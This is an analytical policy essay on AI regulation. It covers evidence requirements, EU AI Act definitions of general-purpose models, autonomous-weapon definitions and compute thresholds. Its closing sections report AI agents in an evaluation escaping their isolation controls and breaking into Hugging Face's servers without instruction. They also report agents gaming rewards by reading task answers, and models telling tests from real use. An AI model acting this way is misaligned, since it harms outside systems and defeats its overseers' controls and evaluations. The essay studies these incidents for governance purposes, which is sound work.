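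Their point about bias can be expressed as a formula. Suppose an agency thinks there is a chance *p* that current models have some dangerous ability, and existing research would have detected the ability, if present, with probability *s*. If the research has found nothing, the chance falls to *p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *ps*). With *p* at 14%, it falls to 1.6% if tests would have caught the ability nine times in ten, but only to about 13% if researchers have barely looked and would have caught it one time in ten. An evidence requirement would exclude the risk in both cases, because the research found nothing in either.

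A good record can mislead in the same way. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues suggest that this success helped engineers discount warnings. Nine safe flights are weak evidence of safety, because even a shuttle with a 28% chance of disaster on each flight would complete nine in a row about one time in twenty.

Casper and colleagues' remedy is to separate two kinds of regulation. "Substantive" rules limit what developers may do, such as releasing a certain model, and weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone them. "Process" rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Since process rules generate evidence, a lack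 of evidence is a reason to adopt them sooner. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures and score seven jurisdictions on them as of February 2025. The European Union had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one.

They answer two objections. The first is that the measures are too burdensome, and they reply that large developers have already promised to do many of them. The second is that process rules will lead to stricter ones. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. The second reply is stronger, because a large company's promise is little evidence of how burdensome the measures would be for a small one.

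Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. The tobacco comparison fits badly with speculative risks. By 1965 doctors had strong evidence that smoking kills, and the industry disputed it, whereas nobody in 2024 had comparable evidence about loss of control. The ozone layer, which they also mention, is a better parallel. Chemists predicted in 1974 that chemicals in spray cans would damage it, and the United States banned most of those sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Well-tested chemistry supported the prediction, and the ban was cheap because substitutes existed.

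Other critics dispute the premise that there will be time to respond. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the inference that AI resembles past technologies because its impacts arrive gradually, but accepts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right for other reasons. *Radical Optionality* bases its case on the years governments need to build the institutions that would oversee transformative AI. Kolt (2024), in a law review article about large but unlikely harms, adds that competition pushes developers to move fast and that they are unlikely to bear the social cost of what goes wrong. Developers therefore have little reason to look for evidence against their own products.

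The *International AI Safety Report*, written by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose useless measures, while those that wait may leave society exposed. The 2025 edition described two partial solutions. Developers can commit in advance to safeguards that new evidence would trigger, or governments can require developers to show that a model is safe before release. Under the second approach, missing evidence delays the model instead of the rule. The 2026 edition retains the dilemma and reports that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. This makes the dilemma worse, because a dangerous ability may not show up until after release.

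Even with good tests, somebody has to bring the results to regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence people cite in comments on federal AI policy. It distinguishes "issue advocates", who introduce evidence that narrows the options towards a policy they favour, from "honest brokers", whose evidence widens the options. An agency that relies on comments from issue advocates can satisfy a strict evidence requirement and still see only part of the relevant evidence.

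### Software flaws from 2024 to 2026

How much warning the evidence gives is partly a factual question. AI systems' ability to find software flaws is a good case to examine because researchers have followed it closely.

In April 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues reported that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 87% of 15 known software flaws when given the published description of each, but only 7% without the descriptions, which suggests it could rarely find flaws itself. In June, Google's Project Naptime gave language models some of a human researcher's tools, such as a debugger, and raised the best score on one set of tests from 5% to 100%. The tests used short, artificial programs, but this was enough evidence for NIST, which cited Google's work a month later and put automated discovery of flaws on its list. In November a Google agent found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite,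 a database program that most phones contain. NIST's filter worked well here, because it admitted the risk before the first well-known case in real software.

In August 2025, automated systems in the final of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA found 77% of the software flaws that the organisers had planted, up from 37% in the semi-final a year before. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Evidence of harm followed in November, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to carry out 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them.

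By 2026 agencies were adjusting their own systems. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST asked for advice on modernising its National Vulnerability Database, the public catalogue of known flaws, to suit AI-powered research. After Anthropic reported the four cases of unauthorised access, NIST and its partners told developers in the October practices to expect that agents would often find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them.

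In its 2024 profile, NIST covered models' ability to find and exploit flaws but assumed that a person would be using it. It described lower barriers for attackers and AI "co-pilots" that would assist them. A company that followed the profile would have tested whether its model could help a hacker, but nothing in the profile would have prompted the company to ask whether the model might break out of the test itself. Both require the same skill, so an agent that exploited flaws uninstructed was only a short step from what NIST had already accepted. NIST still required separate evidence before including that risk.

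Supporters of an evidence requirement can fairly say that there was a warning. Roughly two years passed between tests on artificial programs and agents that broke into real systems, and the early results were public. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about time therefore holds up better here than their critics might expect, but it leaves out that governments took most of those two years to publish advice on uninstructed agents.

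### Excluded risks that still lack evidence

Some of what NIST set aside remains speculative. No developer or government has reported permanently losing control of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and that systems at the time lacked the abilities it would require. No machine exists that exceeds people in every field and pursues its own aims, so nobody has been able to study one. Detailed instructions for handling such a machine would have been guesswork in 2024, and companies would have had to read them alongside more than 200 other actions.

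The evidence requirement also admitted a concern that has so far proved less serious than it sounded. In its discussion of homogenisation, NIST warned of "model collapse", in which models that train too heavily on AI-generated material lose variety and quality. Experiments have shown the effect, but developers have since trained leading models on large amounts of such material without a general collapse, which suggests that laboratory evidence can overstate a risk.

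Requiring risks to be measurable, as OpenAI also does in its own framework, is most useful for deciding how much to write about each one. NIST had little evidence of risk from weapons-related abilities that were still out of reach, but it described the concern in a few paragraphs and recommended monitoring what AI tools could do and which data and equipment they could connect to. It could have done the same for systems that deceive their operators in about half a page.

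## Legal definitions that left systems outside

NIST told its readers that it had set speculative risks aside. Legal drafters can exclude a system without saying so, calling it unlikely or defending the choice. They only have to define the law's subject so that the system doesn't fit. Readers find the gap only when they try to apply the definition to a system the law doesn't mention. The first draft of the AI Act left such a gap for general-purpose AI, and European negotiators took more than two and a half years to agree on how to close it.

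### The AI Act and systems without a purpose

When the European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, it sorted AI systems by "intended purpose". Article 3(12) defined this as the use intended by the provider, the company that puts a system on the market. Annex III listed recruitment as a high-risk use, so a company selling software to rank job applicants would have to meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. A company selling a spam filter would have almost no duties, because the annex did not list that use. The method suited the AI products of the time, most of which did one job.

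GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had offered access to since June 2020, had many uses, including translation, answering questions, and writing essays or code. If OpenAI named no particular use, the proposed AI Act left unclear whether GPT-3 was high-risk. The Commission could later add uses to Annex III, but only within eight listed areas, such as education and policing, so it could not have used that power to add a model that spanned all of them.

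Officials may not have had such models in mind. K&L Gates' *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate On European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) notes that the models had not yet come to public attention when the Commission wrote its proposal. AI researchers already knew about them, however, so the drafters overlooked existing technology rather than failing to predict future technology.

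| Date | Text | Position of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposal, Article 3(12) and Annex III | No separate rule |
| 29 November 2021 | Slovenian draft in the Council, Article 52a | Outside, until somebody gives it a regulated purpose |
| 13 May 2022 | French draft in the Council, Articles 4a–4c | Inside, if it may serve a high-risk use |
| 6 December 2022 | Council position, Articles 3(1b) and 4a–4c | Inside, with the requirements to follow later |
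| 14 June 2023 | Parliament position, Articles 3(1c) and 28b | Duties for makers of "foundation models" |
| 8 December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for those with systemic risk |
| 13 June 2024 | Final Act, Articles 3(63)–3(65) and 51–55 | The same, in final wording |

### The Council excludes general-purpose AI, then includes it

In late 2021, Slovenia chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. Slovenian officials noticed the gap and proposed excluding general-purpose systems. Their draft of 29 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added Article 52a, under which selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself bring that system under the Act. Anyone who gave the system a regulated purpose, or built it into a product that had one,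 would take on the provider's duties. According to the preamble, as quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose".

The same draft mentions generative systems that produce "text, video or images", so the exclusion was not a judgement that the technology was far off. The reason, according to a Council of the EU progress report from the previous week, was that the maker of a general-purpose system may have little or no influence over whether somebody else's product complies. A developer cannot assess the risks of its model in hiring, medicine and policing before it knows who will use the model or how. The Commission's draft also required the training data of high-risk systems to be complete and free of errors. This would have been hopeless for a model trained on much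 of the internet, and governments complained, according to the progress report, that it was almost impossible in most cases.

Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, criticised the Slovenian approach in an opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Open Future's *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe* (2022) quotes her as welcoming the draft's clear duty on whoever puts a general system to a high-risk use, but not its handling of the rest of the problem. Under the draft, a ten-person firm that built a hiring tool on GPT-3 would have had to vouch for training data it had never seen, while the only company able to inspect the data would have had no duty to help.

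France took over the EU Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the exclusion. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records that the French draft of 13 May deleted Article 52a and brought into scope general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems". ChatGPT was released six and a half months later, so its success cannot explain the change.

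The Czech presidency kept these systems in scope. Article 4b of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would have applied the requirements for high-risk systems to them, in a form that the Commission would work out within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Article 4c exempted providers that in good faith ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse, a condition that the seller of a popular chatbot could hardly have met.

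Business groups disliked the result for different reasons. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, wanted general-purpose systems excluded. It argued that including them contradicted the principle of regulating by risk, that the Commission had left them out of its own draft, and that Europe would lose access to systems that used them in high-risk areas. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected to the deferral because it would let officials rather than legislators decide what companies had to do. *Time* magazine later reported that OpenAI had also lobbied in 2022, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

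National ambassadors unanimously approved the Council text on 18 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December.

### Parliament's text and the final definitions

The European Parliament had not yet voted, so it could respond to ChatGPT. It adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (GALA, 2023). It wrote rules for the "foundation model", defined as one trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks (quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*). Under Article 28b, developers would have to show that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have to give clear documentation to companies building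 on their models. These rules dealt directly with the ten-person firm's problem and left nothing for the Commission to fill in later.

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council then had to combine a rule about systems with a rule about models. In November 2023, France and Germany were among the governments that opposed stricter rules for the most powerful models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Together with Italy, they proposed codes of conduct instead. France had brought general-purpose AI into the Council's text 18 months earlier, but a promising French developer, Mistral AI, had since emerged, and it wanted the law to regulate applications rather than the underlying models.

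Spain, which by then held the Council presidency, circulated a compromise on 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It combined light duties for every general-purpose model with further duties for those that posed systemic risks. One of its definitions was still a placeholder, and its computing threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the final Act's 10²⁵. The negotiators reached a deal ten days later, on 8 December.

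Article 3(63) of the final Act covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how the provider puts it on the market. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale.

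The drafters had gradually stopped relying on what a provider intended. In 2021 a system's legal position depended on its intended purpose. The Council's 2022 definition covered systems that the provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions", and Parliament's covered models designed for generality. The final definition depends on what a model can do. The change matters because a definition based on intention can miss unintended abilities, and developers, who train language models mainly to predict text, often discover afterwards what else the models can do.

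The definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, so it keeps up with progress without amendment, but a model can stop meeting it by falling behind the leaders. This is a weakness because a model that can help somebody attack a power grid is no less dangerous once a newer one does it better. The computing threshold partly compensates, since it stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

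### How long general-purpose models went uncovered

The rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

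| Arrival date | Until the rules applied | Until the Commission could enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, June 2020 | 62 months | 74 months |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 32 months | 44 months |

GPT-3's release is the better arrival date because GPT-3 was already a general-purpose model, and the exclusion covered a type of system regardless of popularity. By that measure, the capability arrived 17 months before the Slovenian draft excluded it.

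The early drafts probably account for little of the delay. Nobody had duties under any part of the Act before February 2025, when the bans on certain practices took effect. The duties for high-risk uses, which the Commission listed in 2021, still don't apply. The AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. A company that builds a general-purpose model therefore came under the Act 28 months before a company that sells software to rank job applicants will, even though only the second appeared in the original proposal.

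The late start may have improved the rules. If the Commission had put general-purpose models on its high-risk list in 2021, developers would have faced requirements written for single-purpose products. But that benefit depended on luck, because ChatGPT appeared while Parliament was still working on its position. If it had appeared a year after the Act became law, changing the definitions would have required a new legislative proposal.

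### Agents and the 2026 amendments

The Act as adopted in 2024 does not define an AI agent. Its general definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", so agents fall within the law, and the duties on general-purpose models apply to the model an agent runs on. But whether an agent counts as a high-risk system depends mostly on its intended purpose.

Suppose an employer tells a general office agent to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, someone who changes a general-purpose system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, much as Slovenia proposed in 2021. But if the employer only tells the agent to clear an inbox, the agent might find applications there and rank them. It would have done the same work, though neither the employer nor the developer intended it for recruitment. GPT-3 posed a similar difficulty for the first draft.

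The Omnibus changed supervision more than definitions. It gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions that include law enforcement, border management, finance and the courts. The AI Office would therefore usually supervise an agent that OpenAI builds on an OpenAI model, while a national authority would generally supervise a start-up's agent built on the same model. The Omnibus also added a ninth banned practice from December 2026, using AI to make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, still describes the law as rules for "specific uses of AI".

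So far officials have dealt with agents through the rules on models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, how these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. In one of the incidents, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Commission could ask about them without proof that the agents had a high-risk purpose. But an open letter that Uuk summarises warns that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check. The Act's Advisory Forum, through which outside interests advise the Commission, met on 16 November and discussed agents as one possible subject for its future work.

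### The British definition of an autonomous weapon

The AI Act's first draft had no clear place for systems that already existed, while the British Ministry of Defence adopted a definition for weapons that described machines nobody had built. Its 2011 doctrine note, repeated in substance in 2017, defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" that could also perceive its surroundings and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. A system that followed pre-set rules was only "automated", even if it fired by itself.

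The British definition of an autonomous system excluded the Phalanx gun on Royal Navy ships. Once sailors switch it to automatic mode, Phalanx detects an incoming missile by radar, classifies it as a threat and shoots at it. It didn't count as autonomous because it doesn't understand why the ship is being defended. The definition also excluded a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. The 2011 note even suggested that autonomous systems would in effect be self-aware. Ministers could promise that Britain had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons while ruling out almost nothing that engineers could build at the time.

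*AI in the UK*, a House of Lords committee report published in April 2018, criticised the British definition as out of step with those of most other governments. It argued that this made it hard for Britain to take a meaningful part in talks on autonomous weapons or to help reach an agreed international definition. The report asked for a new definition, in line with the rest of the world's, within eight months. The government replied that summer that it had no plans to change the definition.

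By the time another Lords committee examined AI in weapons in 2023, the ministry had no working definition. In *Proceed with Caution*, published that December, the committee reported that this made it harder to set policy or to negotiate. It proposed defining a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In February 2024 the ministry declined to adopt a definition. It argued that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty to ban such weapons, and that this threatened British defence interests. This suggests that the ministry may have found the 2011 definition convenient for reasons other than clarity.

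Since 2022, British policy has not relied on a definition of "autonomous". The Ministry of Defence instead rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Officials can apply this test to both Phalanx and future robots, but they have to decide case by case how much involvement a context requires. The older definition also did less harm than it could have, because international law requires Britain to review the legality of every new weapon, however it is classified.

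A machine might now meet the 2011 definition. AI agents take a broad instruction, work out what the person wants and choose the steps. Philosophers can dispute whether that is understanding, but a drone that could act on an order to delay a convoy would come much closer to the ministry's description than anything did in 2017, when the ministry thought such weapons unlikely in the near future. If ministers had kept both the definition and the promise, they might now face a real restriction that they had accepted thinking it would have no practical effect.

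### The American alternative

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. The definition does not depend on what the machine understands or how its software works. The Phalanx naval gun system meets it, as does a drone that hunts radars.

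The definition is too broad for the strictest rules to be workable for every weapon it covers, so the department varies the duties. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force with any of these weapons. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but certain defensive systems that people supervise are exempt, such as those protecting a ship against a sudden missile attack. The British ministry kept Phalanx out of the debate through its definition, while the American department included it and wrote down why it needed less scrutiny, so critics can dispute those reasons.

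### General AI in ISO/IEC 22989

International standards bodies also set definitions that other documents use. ISO/IEC 22989, published in July 2022, provides a common vocabulary for AI. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard auditors use to certify how companies manage AI, relies on its terms.

The standard defines narrow AI as a system focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem, and general AI as one that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". A note adds that people often use "general AI" to mean systems that can do everything a person can. The standard's explanatory text classed current systems as narrow and added that nobody yet knew whether general AI would be technically feasible.

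ChatGPT came out about four months later. It could explain a contract, correct a program and draft a letter well enough to satisfy millions of people. That made it general AI under the committee's main definition, which even GPT-3 had arguably met two years earlier, but not in the stronger sense given in the note. Most people who call general AI hypothetical mean the stronger sense, and the committee's explanatory text also makes more sense when read that way. But an auditor who looks up the term finds a modest definition next to a statement that no system meets it.

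The practical harm is small, since a vocabulary standard imposes no duties and ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that use any AI, narrow or general. But if a regulator wrote a rule for "general AI" using the vocabulary standard's term, companies could argue either that the rule covered every leading chatbot or that it covered none. The committee has since worked on an amendment about generative AI.

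### Definitions drawn from the systems and fears of their day

The Commission's officials were looking at products such as hiring software, so they assumed that a system has a purpose. The ISO committee likewise treated the narrowness of existing AI as a fact about the field and wrote it into a document meant to last for years. The British defence ministry instead based its definition of autonomy on what people feared in 2011, a machine with a mind of its own, although weapons that chose their own targets were already in use at sea.

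All three definitions depended on a feature that seemed essential at the time. The Commission's required a purpose, the ministry's required understanding, and the standards committee's relied on a line between narrow and general AI that no system had yet crossed. Drafters could have exposed the weakness with one or two test cases. The Commission and the standards committee could have used GPT-3, and the ministry could have used Phalanx, which had been in service for about 30 years when the ministry wrote its note.

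The American definition has lasted better because it depends on what a weapon does after someone turns it on. It was still written with missiles and drones in mind, though. The directive explicitly excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, and AI agents later began breaking into outside systems over computer networks without instructions to do so.

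## Rules that start at a computing threshold or at release

Under some AI rules, a developer's duties begin once it has used a set amount of computation, or "compute", to train a model, on the assumption that danger comes with very large training runs. Under others, duties begin when the developer releases a model, on the assumption that a model does little harm before release. The first assumption is now in doubt because of efficient Chinese models, and the second because models have carried out a series of break-ins during testing.

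### Estimating training compute

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it on text that they have split into tokens, each about the length of a short word. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The usual estimate of training compute is therefore:

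6 × parameters × training tokens

The result is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, after training its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It has 671 billion parameters, but only the roughly 37 billion that each token passes through count in the formula, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ and put the model on the wrong side of the European threshold.

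| Model | Parameters per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of the EU's 10²⁵ | Share of the US order's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 380% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 33% | 3.3% |

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was well above this threshold, and DeepSeek-V3's was well below it.

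President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the government about their current and planned training runs, their protections against theft of the model, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10²³, so the order evidently didn't treat danger as depending on compute alone.

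No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 exceeded that level, but xAI released it in February 2025, a month after Donald Trump revoked the order. The main threshold therefore probably never applied to a publicly available model, though developers were presumably training some models above it before the revocation.

### Ability that the count misses

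DeepSeek-V3 falls below both thresholds even though it is a stronger model than OpenAI's original GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch also estimates that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of language ability roughly every eight months. At that rate, matching GPT-4 when DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later would take about a sixth of the compute, or 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly what DeepSeek used. The match is partly luck, because GPT-4's compute is an outsider's estimate and Epoch's plausible range for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months. Even at 14 months, developers can build more capable models each year without crossing a fixed threshold.

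Reinforcement learning adds ability that a token count doesn't show. A model attempts problems, and the developer's software reinforces the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek used this method to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. By the company's figures, the work took about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3, and the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 39% to 80%. European officials count reinforcement learning towards a model's total training compute, but an extra 5% still leaves R1 at about a third of their threshold. Counting compute may work better for newer models, because developers have begun to use far more of it for reinforcement learning. xAI indicated that Grok 4, from July 2025, used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its initial training.

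If another company had done the same work on V3, it would probably not have taken on a provider's duties for the result. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on those duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on answers written by a stronger one, takes even less compute. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning that R1 had helped to produce, and one of the resulting models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 73% on the same contest. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. The Act's preamble also counts the compute used to generate training text, which would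 increase this total by less than half, but it doesn't mention the compute used to train the stronger model.

Developers can also make a model more capable after training. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it could use about 172 times as much compute on them. Its training compute was the same both times. OpenAI has since combined 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A threshold for training compute doesn't distinguish that arrangement from a single chatbot.

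### Compute as a first filter

The AI Act addresses some of these problems. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Annex XIII lists what officials should consider, including test results, training data and the number of users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that may qualify. The Commission can also change the threshold to keep up with better algorithms or hardware. Both powers took effect in August 2025, and the Commission had announced no use of either by the end of the year.

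Amending the figure would be of limited help, because no single threshold could include DeepSeek-V3 and leave out Falcon 180B, a weaker model that used slightly more compute. Falcon, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in September 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It scored about 70% on MMLU, a common test made of exam questions, while DeepSeek-V3 scored about 87%. A lower threshold would cover both, along with many other models that pose little risk, and a higher one would exempt some models that deserve attention. The power to designate individual models is more useful, but officials need evidence of what a model can do before they can use that power, and for a foreign company's model that evidence may come only after release.

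*Training Compute Thresholds* (Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, 2024) argues that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, but not to decide which safeguards a model needs. More compute tends to produce more capable models, and developers can calculate how much they will use before they start training. A compute threshold also spares small organisations. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. At the same efficiency and price, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $17 million, which is more than most universities and start-ups can afford.

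In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. R1 and the smaller models derived from it, released the following January, are good evidence for her view. Her objection is strongest against rules that place no duties on developers below the threshold. Biden's order required no reports from those developers. In Europe, the maker of a smaller general-purpose model still has basic duties, and the Commission can add to them.

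The filter also depends on honest reporting. Outsiders can apply the formula to Llama and DeepSeek-V3 because their developers published the numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish them for their leading models, so researchers have to estimate the computing used from clues such as the number of chips and the length of training.

### Rules that wait for release

A developer knows a model's training compute in advance, so a rule based on it can apply before anybody uses the model. Biden's order worked this way, but the AI Act does so only in part. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. But under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world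 conditions, though the drafters had planned trials in mind, not a laboratory test that escapes into the real world.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* makes a similar choice. A model with a "High" level of some dangerous capability needs safeguards against severe harm before deployment. Only the level above, "Critical", requires them during development as well.

There are sensible reasons for rules to start at release. A model with a billion users can do harm in far more ways than one with fifty testers, and many of the dangers that companies worry about, such as help with biological weapons, require a malicious user. Product law has traditionally applied from the point of sale, when regulators can see what they are regulating. Rules that apply before release could also hinder safety work. Evaluators often have to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so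 requiring every safeguard during testing would leave them knowing less about the danger.

Those reasons depend on people causing the harm with the model as their tool. An agent that can find and exploit software flaws on its own could cause harm without a customer using it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI staff had reduced some safeguards to measure that ability fully. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories,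 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

In its first disclosure, OpenAI attributed the breach to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". In a report on 26 August, it attributed the breach mainly to an internal research model, similar in scale to Sol, that it did not plan to release, 日本時事新聞 reported. A rule that starts at release applies late to a pre-release model and never applies to a model that the company keeps for itself.

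An internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised a second alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. The company began treating the matter as a security incident on 5 July. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. In one case an agent exploited a flaw to read the answer to a task, copied it, and was rewarded for finishing. A model trained this way can learn dangerous behavior months before anyone reviews it for release.

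OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools, or every case of inference (running a trained model). It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, which was models that staff used internally and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. The safety programme left the rest out of scope because of a ranking of risks that probably looked reasonable at the time. Wider monitoring might have produced earlier or clearer alerts, but it would not have been enough without a rule for how to respond, because people saw the June alert and let the evaluation continue.

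Anthropic disclosed similar cases of its own after OpenAI's announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was still developing had hacked an outside system, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). An independent testing company had set up the test incorrectly and given the model internet access. Rules that apply only inside a developer's own laboratory would not cover a case like that, because developers also send unreleased models to outside testers.

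### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then examined each kind of work separately before letting that work resume. By 18 August it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned run.

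The August rules required stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model, and network controls designed to keep a single failure from opening a path to the internet. For models at least as capable as Sol, they also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. The company applied stricter terms to a coming model, Astra, which it thought might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

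The uncovered period lasted a little under three months if it began in late May, when staff first saw models reach the internet, and ended with the August rules. A company can act faster than the AI Act's negotiators did because it doesn't need anyone else's agreement, and this company had also been a victim of the breach.

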